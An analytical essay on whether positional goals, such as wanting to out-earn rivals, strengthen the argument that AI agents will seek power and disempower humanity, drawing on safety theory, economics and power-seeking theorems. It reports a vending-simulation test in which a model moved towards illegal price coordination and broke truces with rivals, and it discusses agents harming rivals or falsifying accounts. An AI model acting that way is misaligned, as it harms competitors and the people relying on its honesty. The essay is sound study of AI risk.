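# Does positional motivation change the case that AI agents will seek power?

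## The argument that AI agents will seek power

An AI agent is a computer system that makes plans towards a goal and carries them out largely on its own. Suppose one owner tells an agent to earn as much money as it can, and another owner tells a second agent to earn more than its competitors. The first agent has an absolute goal, because its success depends only on its own earnings. The second has a positional goal, because its success depends on how its earnings compare with its competitors' earnings. If a competitor goes bankrupt, the second agent is better off at once, whereas the first gains only if it picks up some of the competitor's customers.

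Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will tend to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and that they may take it from humanity in the process. Their usual examples (a chess robot, a machine that makes paperclips, another that computes digits of pi) have absolute goals. Few of these writers have asked whether an agent with a positional goal would try harder to gain resources and weaken others.

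Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, already has tests that come close to comparing the two agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its bank balance at the end. In the "arena" version, several models compete at one location, and each model's mission is to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the arena. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 and $8,094, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, averaged $10,537 and $7,930. The effect of the different goal can't be determined from these figures, because the models in the arena also had rivals for the same customers.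 Isolating it would require a test that kept the shared location and changed only the instruction.

### From a chess robot to human disempowerment

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) uses as its main example a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards, so it will act to prevent that. It will also want space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

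Other agents come into the argument early. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system will have reason to take resources that other agents hold, whether by trade or by theft, domination or murder. It will also want to reach unclaimed resources first, partly to keep others from using them. So an agent can have reason to weaken others without caring how it ranks against them. In this version, the robot wants to win as many games as possible against good players. Each win is another player's loss, but the robot counts only its own wins, so it gains nothing when a rival robot loses to someone else. It also needs good opponents, because only wins against them count.

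The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) based the argument on two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so high intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he discussed were survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

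Bostrom came close to the positional question when he discussed resources. People accumulate far more than they need to live, and he attributed much of this to social motives such as status. But he argued that a superintelligence with no society to compete in need not stop at a modest level. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and getting more would take far less effort, since one self-copying space probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything that mattered to it.

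If that is right, a positional goal could add only so much, because an agent that already wants everything within reach cannot want much more. But Bostrom was describing an agent without serious rivals. Where agents of similar power compete, he thought, expansion may not be worthwhile, and strategy complicates matters in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". Positional goals could make the most difference in this case, which he left open, because a positional agent needs others to compare itself with.

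Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, later turned these ideas into an argument about the years up to 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates its six premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals are acceptable to people, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
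4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, whereas Thorstad treats them separately. Instrumental convergence supports the fourth premise directly, because power is useful to agents with many different goals. It also supports the third, since designers would struggle to find a useful goal that power would not help achieve.

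The argument starts from the claim that power is useful for most goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) identifies two further premises the argument needs to reach the conclusion of catastrophe. One is that developers cannot be very confident, before they first deploy an agent, that training has removed the tendency to seek power that most goals would produce. The other is that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity. It might gain power and leave people powerless, use that power for a ruinous final goal, or find that wiping people out is its best route to power. Tarsney defends only the starting claim and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

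### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things, including power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Carlsmith's argument depends on this last claim.

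Thorstad illustrates the gap between the first two claims with his own case. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent has many goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. The gap between the second and third claims is wider still. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anybody seeks permanent control over the human race.

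Defenders usually reply that AI systems will be misaligned and so will lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that ordinary misalignment is not enough, because a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if agents assign far too little disvalue to human disempowerment, or want something else so strongly that an attainable amount of it would outweigh that disvalue. He finds no good case that developers will build such agents. As part of his evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

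That is weak evidence about conduct, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does when profit is at stake. TechRepublic reports that in the vending arena, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law but later moved towards similar coordination. It also broke 11 truces with rival models. This behaviour supports Goal Pursuit, but it gives little support to the catastrophic version, because cheating in a simulated snack trade is very different from disempowering humanity.

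### Expected utility and games

Much of this literature models an agent as maximising expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action. Omohundro defended the model by arguing that agents that depart from it can waste time and energy. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles without ending up better off. Tarsney also uses the model, but he doubts the arguments that every highly optimised agent must fit it.

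In a hypothetical example, two vending agents, A and B, operate at the same location. Each can hold its price or cut it, and each agent's weekly takings depend on what both agents choose. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any published study.

| | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A $100, B $100 | A $60, B $90 |
| A cuts | A $90, B $60 | A $50, B $50 |

Suppose A thinks B is as likely to cut as to hold. If A's utility is its own takings, its expected utility is 80 from holding (half of 100 plus half of 60) and 70 from cutting, so A holds. If A's utility is its lead over B, its expected utility is −15 from holding (half of 0 plus half of −30) and +15 from cutting, so A cuts.

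In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own choice. When both agents want money, the only equilibrium here is for both to hold, because holding earns an agent $10 more whatever the other does. When both want a lead, both cut, because cutting improves an agent's lead by $30 whatever the other does. Each ends up with $50 instead of the $100 it would have had if both had held, and neither has a lead.

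In a constant-sum game, such as a single game of chess, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The price game is constant-sum when both agents want a lead over the other, because their leads always add up to zero. They therefore have no shared interest in avoiding a price war. If both agents want money instead, they do share that interest, because their joint takings can range from $100 to $200.

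However, this contrast depends on the numbers. If any agent that cut its price earned an extra $20, agents that want money would cut too, since $110 is more than $100 and $70 is more than $60. The two kinds of agent would then behave identically, so nobody could tell from their prices which goal they had.

### Which of the three claims a positional goal could affect

Positional motivation changes Goal Realization least. Money and computing power help an agent out-earn its competitors much as they help it earn a lot. But an agent with a positional goal can also advance it by leaving its competitors with less.

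The difference could be large for Goal Pursuit, because this claim is about what an agent does after weighing everything it cares about. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work, and he sets out what such an agent would have to weigh. The agent compares its best way of seizing power with its best alternative. Its choice depends on how content it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of ending up with $10 million and a life on the run. If she had the positional goal of being richer than her colleagues, she would become less content with honest work whenever they got a raise. How much the $10 million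 was worth to her would also depend on what they had.

She could still dislike lying and stealing after all this, and similar scruples keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. But one of his reasons for not robbing it is that he values the welfare of others. A purely absolute goal includes no concern for their welfare, while an agent that wants the largest possible lead counts their losses as its gains. That agent would need stronger scruples from elsewhere in its motivation to hold it back.

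A positional goal could matter most for the claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which it could either strengthen or weaken. If an agent wants the widest possible lead over human beings, their loss of power is part of its goal rather than a side effect. If it compares itself only with other AI agents, human losses don't directly advance its goal. An agent that only has to earn more than two other vending machines achieves its goal once it is a dollar ahead.

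The argument also depends heavily on how hard it is to take power. Carlsmith points out that if a superintelligent agent could take over the world easily and by many routes, it would have little reason to worry about failing, and it could probably find a route that its scruples allowed. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to motivate it, and either an absolute or a positional goal could produce that preference. When success is uncertain and the agent has a lot to lose, a slight preference is no longer enough, and an agent that also values its rivals' losses might take a gamble that an agent with an absolute goal would refuse.

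## What makes a goal positional

The vocabulary for positional motives comes from economics, where it first described goods. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which tried to explain why people stayed so attached to economic growth when its results kept disappointing them. Growth can supply ever more food and clothing, but there are only so many paintings by Old Masters, plots of land by the sea and jobs at the top of an organisation. Once people have enough food and clothing, they start to want these other things, which growth can't provide for everybody.

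Hirsch never clearly defined the term, and later writers used it in different ways. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) concludes from Hirsch's book that he meant scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term. On this reading, "positional" describes how people get these goods. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants, so an applicant's chances depend on how she ranks against the others. When the others stay in education longer, she has to as well, and they all spend more to compete for the same three jobs.

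None of these applicants needs to care about status. Someone may want a house by the sea purely for the view and still have to outbid everyone else who wants it. Agents can therefore compete for Hirsch's positional goods even when all of them have absolute goals.

The economist Robert Frank took up the term in the 1980s and shifted its meaning from how scarce a good is to how people value it. He calls a good positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. His 2005 paper *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* illustrates this with two choices between imaginary worlds. The first is between living in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 square feet, and living in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. The second is between four weeks of holiday a year while others get six, and two weeks while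 others get one. Frank reports that most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house in the first case and the four weeks of holiday in the second. He concludes that housing is a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one, although people care to some extent about the absolute and relative amounts of both.

If Frank is right, people will work too much and buy too much housing. Each household works more to buy a bigger house than its neighbours, but the neighbours do the same, so everyone ends up with less leisure and no better position. Frank compares this to a military arms race, and points out that it happens only because people care more about their relative position in housing than in leisure. If they minded having less leisure than their neighbours as much as having a smaller house, the two concerns would offset each other. A positional goal can thus shift an agent's effort towards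 the things on which it compares itself with others, without making it want more of everything.

Frank also argues that natural selection gave people these concerns. In a famine, those who had more than others got fed, and the rest often starved. Falling behind local rivals could be fatal and distant people hardly mattered, so he expects people to compare themselves mainly with those nearby. A positional agent's reference group is the set of agents with whom it compares itself. We can't infer from this evolutionary argument who would be in an AI agent's reference group.

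### How much weight people give to position

Goals can be partly positional. Let x be an agent's own holdings and m the average holdings of the others in its reference group. The formula for a mixed goal is then

u = x − βm

where β is the relative weight, meaning how much a gain by others counts against the agent. When β is 0 the goal is purely absolute, and when β is 1 the agent cares only about its lead over the average. At 0.4, an extra dollar for everyone else cancels 40 cents of the agent's own gains.

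Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, estimated this weight from a survey of 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. The students chose which of two societies would make an imaginary grandchild most content. In society A, the grandchild earned the equivalent of $1,000 a month and the average was $1,200. In society B, the average was $800, and the grandchild's income fell from $1,000 to about $667 over seven questions. A student who is indifferent between the societies when the grandchild would earn $900 in B has a β of 0.25, the value at which 1,000 − 1,200β equals 900 − 800β. A student who would choose B at $900 has a higher β.

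The average weight was 0.40 for income. Similar questions about particular goods gave averages of 0.51 for housing, 0.50 for cars, 0.37 for insurance and 0.36 for holidays. Frank would expect this order, but the gap between housing and holidays is modest, and absolute size counted for about half even for housing. These averages also describe few students well. For income, 44% had a weight below one eighth, while 31% chose society B every time, even when it meant giving up a third of the grandchild's income.

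Under the formula, anyone with a β above 0.25 should choose the smaller house in Frank's example, but only someone with a β above 0.4 should choose the shorter holiday. A person with a β of 0.3 for both goods would therefore choose the smaller house and the longer holiday, as most people do. This means the answers alone don't show that housing is more positional than holidays, a problem Frank doesn't mention. Alpizar and colleagues set nearly the same thresholds for every good, so the difference they found between goods, though smaller, is better evidence.

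A much larger survey found less positional concern. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather earn €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000, or €4,000 while others earned €6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference. Of the respondents, 32.8% chose €3,000, the positional answer. The positional share was 25.3% for working hours and 16.4% for debt. The question about their own child's IQ was the only one for which more people chose the positional answer than the absolute one.

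The income question has the same threshold, 0.25, as one of the Costa Rican questions, where 52% of the students with consistent answers exceeded it. The option of having no preference may explain part of the gap. The samples may also explain part of it, since the students answered for a grandchild and a broad sample of adults answered for themselves. It would be unwise to treat any single number from these surveys as the human value of β.

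The low figure for debt fits an earlier result. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported in 2005 that people were more positional about good things than bad ones, and that health and safety were among the least positional matters.

Such answers may not measure a concern for position. Alpizar and colleagues suspected that some students always picked the same kind of society to avoid having to think, or because they liked to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status. They also noted that a survey makes every good equally visible. In ordinary life a neighbour's car is much easier to see than her insurance policy, so insurance may be less positional than they estimated.

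A more basic objection is that people who choose the positional answer may really want equality. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated Solnick and Hemenway's design but added an option for respondents to express a preference for equality. Most chose it, and Celse concluded that the original result was an artefact of offering only two unequal worlds.

Behringer and colleagues tested whether people who compare themselves with others more often are more likely to give positional answers. They asked people how often they made such comparisons and scored the replies from 1 to 7. Each additional point on this scale was associated with a 3.7 percentage point higher chance of a positional answer about income, and a 4.0 percentage point higher chance for a child's IQ. The association was weaker for working hours and not statistically significant for debt. This is good evidence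 that comparison plays some part in positional answers, but it doesn't answer Celse's objection, because people who dislike inequality also have to compare themselves with others.

Position can also affect how much people say they would work. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, had university students choose repeatedly between higher income and shorter hours. When the choice affected how their income compared with other people's, the share choosing higher income rose from 36% to 47%, though most still chose shorter hours.

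### Rank, lead and share

A purely positional goal can take at least three forms. A rank-based goal scores the agent by its place in an order, a difference-based goal by its lead over others, and a share-based goal by its fraction of the total. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2026) measures a person's rank as the share of people below them plus half the share of those level with them. For a small group, let N be the number of other agents, L the number who have less than the agent, and E the number who have the same amount.

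Suppose three agents hold 10, 8 and 2 units of some resource. In a second situation, everyone's holdings double. In a third, the agents start again from 10, 8 and 2, but the second agent loses 4 units and nobody else gains them. The table gives the first agent's score in each situation.

| Goal | Formula | 10, 8, 2 | 20, 16, 4 | 10, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | x | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Rank-based | (L + ½E) / N | 1 | 1 | 1 |
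| Difference-based | x − m | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Share-based | x / (x + Nm) | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Mixed, β = 0.5 | x − 0.5m | 7.5 | 15 | 8.5 |

These illustrative calculations show that the word "positional" by itself predicts behaviour poorly. Doubling all holdings does nothing for the first agent under a rank-based or share-based goal, but helps it under a difference-based goal. Cutting the second agent's holdings helps the first agent under the difference-based, share-based and mixed goals. It gains nothing under the rank-based goal, because it was already first. It might still want the cut to reduce the risk of being overtaken later, but only as a means of staying first.

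The agent at the bottom, however, has 2 units against an average of 9 for the others, so it is 7 behind. After everything doubles, it is 14 behind, so if its goal is difference-based, it would prefer that nobody had grown. Even with a β of 0.5, its score falls from −2.5 to −5, although it has twice as much as before.

Goals based on lead and goals based on share can also favor different actions. Suppose the first agent could start a war that would leave the three with 6, 3 and 1. The war would destroy half of all resources, including 4 of the first agent's 10 units. An agent with a difference-based goal would not start it, because its lead over the others' average would shrink from 5 to 4, but an agent with a share-based goal would, because its share would rise from 50% to 60%.

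A difference-based goal also has to specify whose holdings count. The first agent leads the average by 5 and its nearest rival by 2. If its goal is to increase its lead over the average, it gains equally when either of the others loses a unit. If its goal is to increase its lead over the nearest rival, it has no reason to reduce the holdings of the third agent, which holds 2. This choice did not arise in the price game between two vending agents, because with one rival the average and the nearest rival are the same. The instruction in the vending arena, to make more money than the others, is closer to a rank-based goal, although a model could easily interpret it as an instruction to win by as much as possible.

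Three agents that have the same kind of purely positional goal and compare themselves with each other are playing a constant-sum game, like the two vending agents that both wanted a lead. Their shares always add up to 100%, for example, and their rank scores to 1.5. In Xiao's words, moving one person up "necessarily pushes another down". Mixed goals leave the agents some common interest in growth. If all three have the same β, their scores add up to (1 − β) times their total holdings, so this common interest shrinks steadily as β approaches 1. With a β of 0.5, their scores add up to 10 at first and 20 after the doubling.

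Hirsch's goods are a special case because their total is fixed. If agents are dividing 20 units between them, one agent can gain a unit only if the others lose one. Gaining a unit therefore raises an agent's holdings, its lead over the average and its share together, so an agent that wants as much seafront as possible ranks outcomes the same way as one that wants the largest share. Difference-based and share-based goals can change an agent's choices only where the total can grow or shrink, for example because agents can produce more or destroy what others have.

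### Ordinal and cardinal status

Economists call status ordinal when only a person's rank matters and cardinal when the size of the gaps matters too. Difference-based and share-based goals are cardinal. *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018) draws the same distinction in political philosophy.

The choice between them can reverse a prediction. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) studies a large population in which people with different incomes decide how much to spend on things that others can see. In earlier models with ordinal status, greater inequality generally reduced this spending, roughly because a little extra spending overtakes many people when incomes are bunched together but few when they are spread out. In those models, each person also spends to stay ahead of those below, so a change only in the incomes of the very rich has no effect on anyone poorer.

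Hopkins shows that when status is cardinal, meaning that people care about the size of the gap between themselves and others, extra spending by the rich leaves everyone below them further behind and gives those people a reason to spend more too. Greater inequality can then raise spending at most income levels and make people at every level worse off. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019), in *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status*, found that the case for using income taxes to curb wasteful status spending also depends on which kind of status people seek.

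The same would apply to AI agents. Suppose one agent is far ahead of the rest. If the others have rank-based goals and can't realistically catch up, they have little reason to react to its latest gains. If they have difference-based goals, every further gain by the leader leaves them worse off, so they have a reason to slow it down even if they will never overtake it.

### Spite, envy and leads that are only a means

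Spite is a wish to frustrate the preferences of others for its own sake. A positional agent cares instead about what others have. Most people want money, so taking it from them will usually serve both kinds of agent. But suppose a rich man decides to become a monk and gladly gives away his fortune. An agent that wants to be the richest is better off, but a spiteful agent gains nothing, because the man did what he wanted. If he then plants a garden that he loves but that nobody would pay for, the spiteful agent has a reason to destroy it and the positional agent has none.

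An agent with a positional goal could also be glad when others are happy, but this goodwill wouldn't always prevent harm. Suppose that an agent's utility is its lead over the others' average wealth plus some amount for their happiness, and that it holds 10 units while the others hold 8 and 2. Cutting the second agent's holdings from 8 to 4 would raise its lead by 2. If the resulting unhappiness lowered its utility by more than 2, it would leave the second agent alone. If the unhappiness counted for less, it would make the cut and regret the harm, though it would prefer a painless way of getting further ahead, such as persuading its rival to work less and enjoy life more. If its goal were based on rank instead, it would already be first and would gain nothing from the cut, so its goodwill would be enough to stop it.

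In biology, "spite" means behaviour that harms both the actor and its target. A positional agent can be spiteful in this sense without ill will. If the first agent spends 1 unit to destroy 4 of the second agent's, it has 9 and the others have 4 and 2. It is poorer, but its lead over the others' average has grown from 5 to 6.

Envy is easier to mistake for a positional goal, because an envious agent really does care about how its holdings compare with others'. It minds being behind but takes no pleasure in being ahead. Hopkins covers envy and several related motives with one formula. Let D be the total amount by which those above an agent exceed it, and A the total amount by which it exceeds those below, each divided by the number of other agents. Its status is then

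S = −pD − qA

where p and q are the weights on being behind and being ahead. (Hopkins calls them α and β, but his β is not the relative weight used above.) An envious agent has a positive p and a q of zero. An inequity-averse agent has positive values for both, so it dislikes being behind and also dislikes being ahead, usually less strongly. A rivalrous agent has a positive p and a negative q, so it enjoys being ahead. If q is exactly −p, the formula reduces to p times the agent's lead over the average, which is a difference-based goal.

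Cutting the second agent from 8 to 4 again shows how the motives differ. The first agent is never behind, so its D stays at zero while its A rises from 5 to 7. It is indifferent to the cut if it is envious, would rather the cut had not happened if it is inequity-averse, and is pleased if it is rivalrous. The agent at the bottom welcomes the cut under all three motives, because its D falls from 7 to 5 and its A stays at zero. An observer therefore can't tell whether an agent is envious or rivalrous while it is behind. The observer has to see what the agent does once it has caught up, because an envious agent will stop there.

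The motive also affects who would gain from restraint. Hopkins finds that when people are rivalrous, they all waste effort on status, and a planner could make everyone better off by limiting their spending. When people are inequity-averse, the limits that maximise total welfare leave the rich worse off, because the rich have to cut back for the sake of those below them. A leader with no positional goal of its own might therefore be harder to persuade to accept a limit than a rivalrous leader.

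Finally, an agent may want a lead only as a means to something else. Frank thought that most wasteful competition was of this kind. He argued that it comes less from envy than from rewards that depend on relative spending. A family that doesn't keep up with what others spend on housing may have to send its children to a below-average school. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose account Tyssedal discusses, give the example of legal representation. Someone who wants to win a lawsuit needs a better lawyer than her opponent has, but once the case is over she has no reason to care how good her opponent's lawyer is.

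An agent may also want only to appear ahead of others. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the wish to be richer than others from the wish to be seen as richer. An agent with only the second wish could satisfy it by falsifying its accounts, but that wouldn't help an agent that wanted to have more.

An agent is harder to classify when its absolute goal forces it to compete all the time. Suppose an AI agent wants only to cure a disease, but the government gives all of next year's computing power to whichever laboratory has the most this year. The agent will fight for first place and may try to reduce what the other laboratories have, just as an agent with a rank-based goal would. If the government guaranteed it enough computing power whatever its rank, it would stop competing and work on the cure, while the agent with the rank-based goal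 would keep competing. But if no such guarantee is ever offered, observers may never see the two behave differently.

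## What the power-seeking theorems say about positional goals

Several researchers have tried to formalize the argument that AI agents will seek power. They define power precisely and prove that agents with most goals, or with any goal, will prefer options that give them more of it. Theorems this general should also cover positional goals, but the researchers don't apply them to such goals, so the positional examples in this section are illustrative calculations, not published results.

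### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This is a finite list of states the world can be in, with the actions available in each state and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and at each step the agent collects the reward of the state it is in. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total.

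In their main example, the agent starts in a state with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two further states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. The third leads to a similar room on the right, where it can stay in either. Once it has entered a room, it can't go back.

Their measure, POWER, is roughly the average value an agent could attain from a state over many possible reward functions. They leave out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite for very patient agents:

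POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of an optimal policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets a single random reward forever. In the right-hand room, a state from which the agent can reach and keep either of two rewards has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers. For a very patient agent, the state on the left where it can stay has a POWER of 7/12.

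These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If only shutdown carried a reward, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and look at all its permutations, which are the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one you start from, the claim is true for at least as many of its permutations as the opposite claim is.

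The proof pairs each reward function that makes it better to go left with one that makes it better to go right. The right-hand room offers a copy of everything the left-hand room offers, plus something extra, so swapping the rewards of the two rooms turns the first kind of reward function into the second. At least as many reward functions therefore favor going right as going left. Shutdown is usually not optimal for a similar reason. For an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run, shutdown is one of several places to end up, and most permutations put the highest reward somewhere else.

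However, the choice that leaves more options open is not always the best one. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post correcting the interpretation of an earlier version of the theorem, gives the example of a student choosing between college and trade school. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third career, and the student can still go to college afterwards, so trade school gives her more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one for her, there is a two-thirds chance that she should go straight to college.

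### Permuting the wish to win

A positional goal fits this framework if the states include what other agents have. The other agents are then part of the environment and don't make choices of their own. Later work on POWER with several agents removes this restriction.

Suppose an agent can either end a contest now and stay ahead of its rival forever, or continue and become level with its rival. If it continues, it can then either stay level or fall behind forever. With random rewards, ending the contest has a POWER of 1/2 and continuing has a POWER of 2/3. Being ahead forever has the same POWER as being behind forever, because each gives the agent a single random reward.

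One rank-based reward gives 1 for being ahead, ½ for being level and 0 for being behind. The table shows all six ways of assigning these rewards to the three outcomes.

| Ahead | Level | Behind | What a patient agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | Ends the contest |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | Ends the contest |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | Continues |
| 0 | 1 | ½ | Continues |
| ½ | 0 | 1 | Continues |
| 0 | ½ | 1 | Continues |

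Four of the six agents continue, as we would expect from the theorem. But only the agent in the first row always prefers a higher rank to a lower one, and it ends the contest. Three of the others would rather be behind than ahead. The theorem holds for most permutations, but the one positional agent is an exception. Similarly, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* notes that most far-sighted agents would postpone the end of a game of tic-tac-toe, whereas an agent that wants to win has good reason to take the winning square.

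More detailed states make the problem worse. If the agent and its rival can each hold 0, 1 or 2 units, there are nine states. When the reward is the agent's lead, there are 15,120 ways to assign the reward values to those states. One of them is the agent's lead, another is its rival's lead, and nearly all the rest have no sensible interpretation. Absolute goals have the same problem. When the reward is the agent's own holdings, there are 1,680 ways to assign the values, and in most of them holding more isn't consistently better.

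We could try to make the theorem apply by allowing only permutations that preserve a positional goal. If the goal is the agent's lead, these permutations only swap states with the same lead, so they leave the reward function unchanged. That leaves one agent with one goal, and we have to work out directly what it would do.

### A theorem that covers every goal

Tarsney uses decision trees instead of rewards collected over time. Each plan for moving through the tree gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. Each position in the tree therefore has a set of lotteries the agent can choose from, and an agent with more power has a larger set.

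He defines "larger" in several ways. Under inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Interiority is stricter because it requires the smaller set of lotteries to lie inside the larger one, away from its edges. The agent could then start from any lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability between outcomes in any direction, and the larger set would still contain the result.

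Tarsney then considers an agent with a random utility function. He assumes that every permutation of its utilities is equally likely, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. His Proposition 1 is that this agent is more likely than not to choose a position with more power in the sense of inclusion. The extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, even if it has no use for them.

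Proposition 2 is stronger. If one position gives more power in the sense of interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it. This is because moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one in the agent's best lottery from the smaller set produces a lottery that the agent prefers and that the larger set contains. The proof uses only the agent's own ranking of the outcomes and doesn't count permutations, so it covers positional agents as well as absolute ones.

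Suppose an agent has a one-third chance each of ending up ahead, level or behind. More computing power would let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the others. If it wants to be ahead, and values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.7. An agent that cared only about being level would also gain, as would one that wanted to be behind. Tarsney points out that such agents will also run some risk to improve their position. The agent that wants to be ahead would try to get the computing power even if the attempt had a 28% chance of failing and leaving it behind.

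But if its rival gets the same computing power and the advantages cancel out, the agent again has a one-third chance of each outcome, so it would give up nothing for the change. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because the set of lotteries over the agent's position has not grown.

Whether an option increases an agent's power depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the agent and its rival each hold 10 units, and an option would give each of them 10 more. The agent can throw away its own units but can't take or discard its rival's.

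- If the outcomes record only the agent's own holdings, its power grows, because it could previously end up with anything from 0 to 10 and can now end up with anything from 0 to 20.
- If the outcomes record only its position, nothing changes, because it can be level or behind in both cases.
- If the outcomes record both agents' holdings, neither set includes the other, because the rival has 10 in every outcome of one set and 20 in every outcome of the other. Propositions 1 and 2 then don't apply.

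Tarsney admits that treating money, energy or computing power as useful for any end takes some idealisation. For a positional agent, this includes assuming that its rivals don't get the same. When outcomes record everyone's holdings, a gain in power in the sense of interiority must also let the agent raise or lower what its rivals have. An agent with an absolute goal could ignore this ability, but it may be the most useful part of a positional agent's new power.

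### Winning and not losing

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that, unless we know something about agents' goals, we can't place every situation on a single scale of power and predict that agents will tend to move up it. His proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can eliminate any single outcome and make the others equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

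An agent that can end up ahead, level or behind has two options. The first rules out being behind and gives it a 50% chance of being ahead and a 50% chance of being level. The second gives it a 60% chance of being ahead, a 20% chance of being level and a 20% chance of being behind. An agent that cares only about winning prefers the second option, while one that is envious in Hopkins's sense prefers the first. If being ahead is worth 1 and being behind is worth 0, the agent prefers the first option whenever being level is worth more than one third.

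Tarsney describes this as a difference between hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents. An agent that finds few outcomes good wants the power to bring those about, while an agent that finds most outcomes good wants protection from the few bad ones. Positional agents can be either. In a group of a hundred, an agent that has to be first is very hard to please, and one that only wants to avoid being last is very easy to please.

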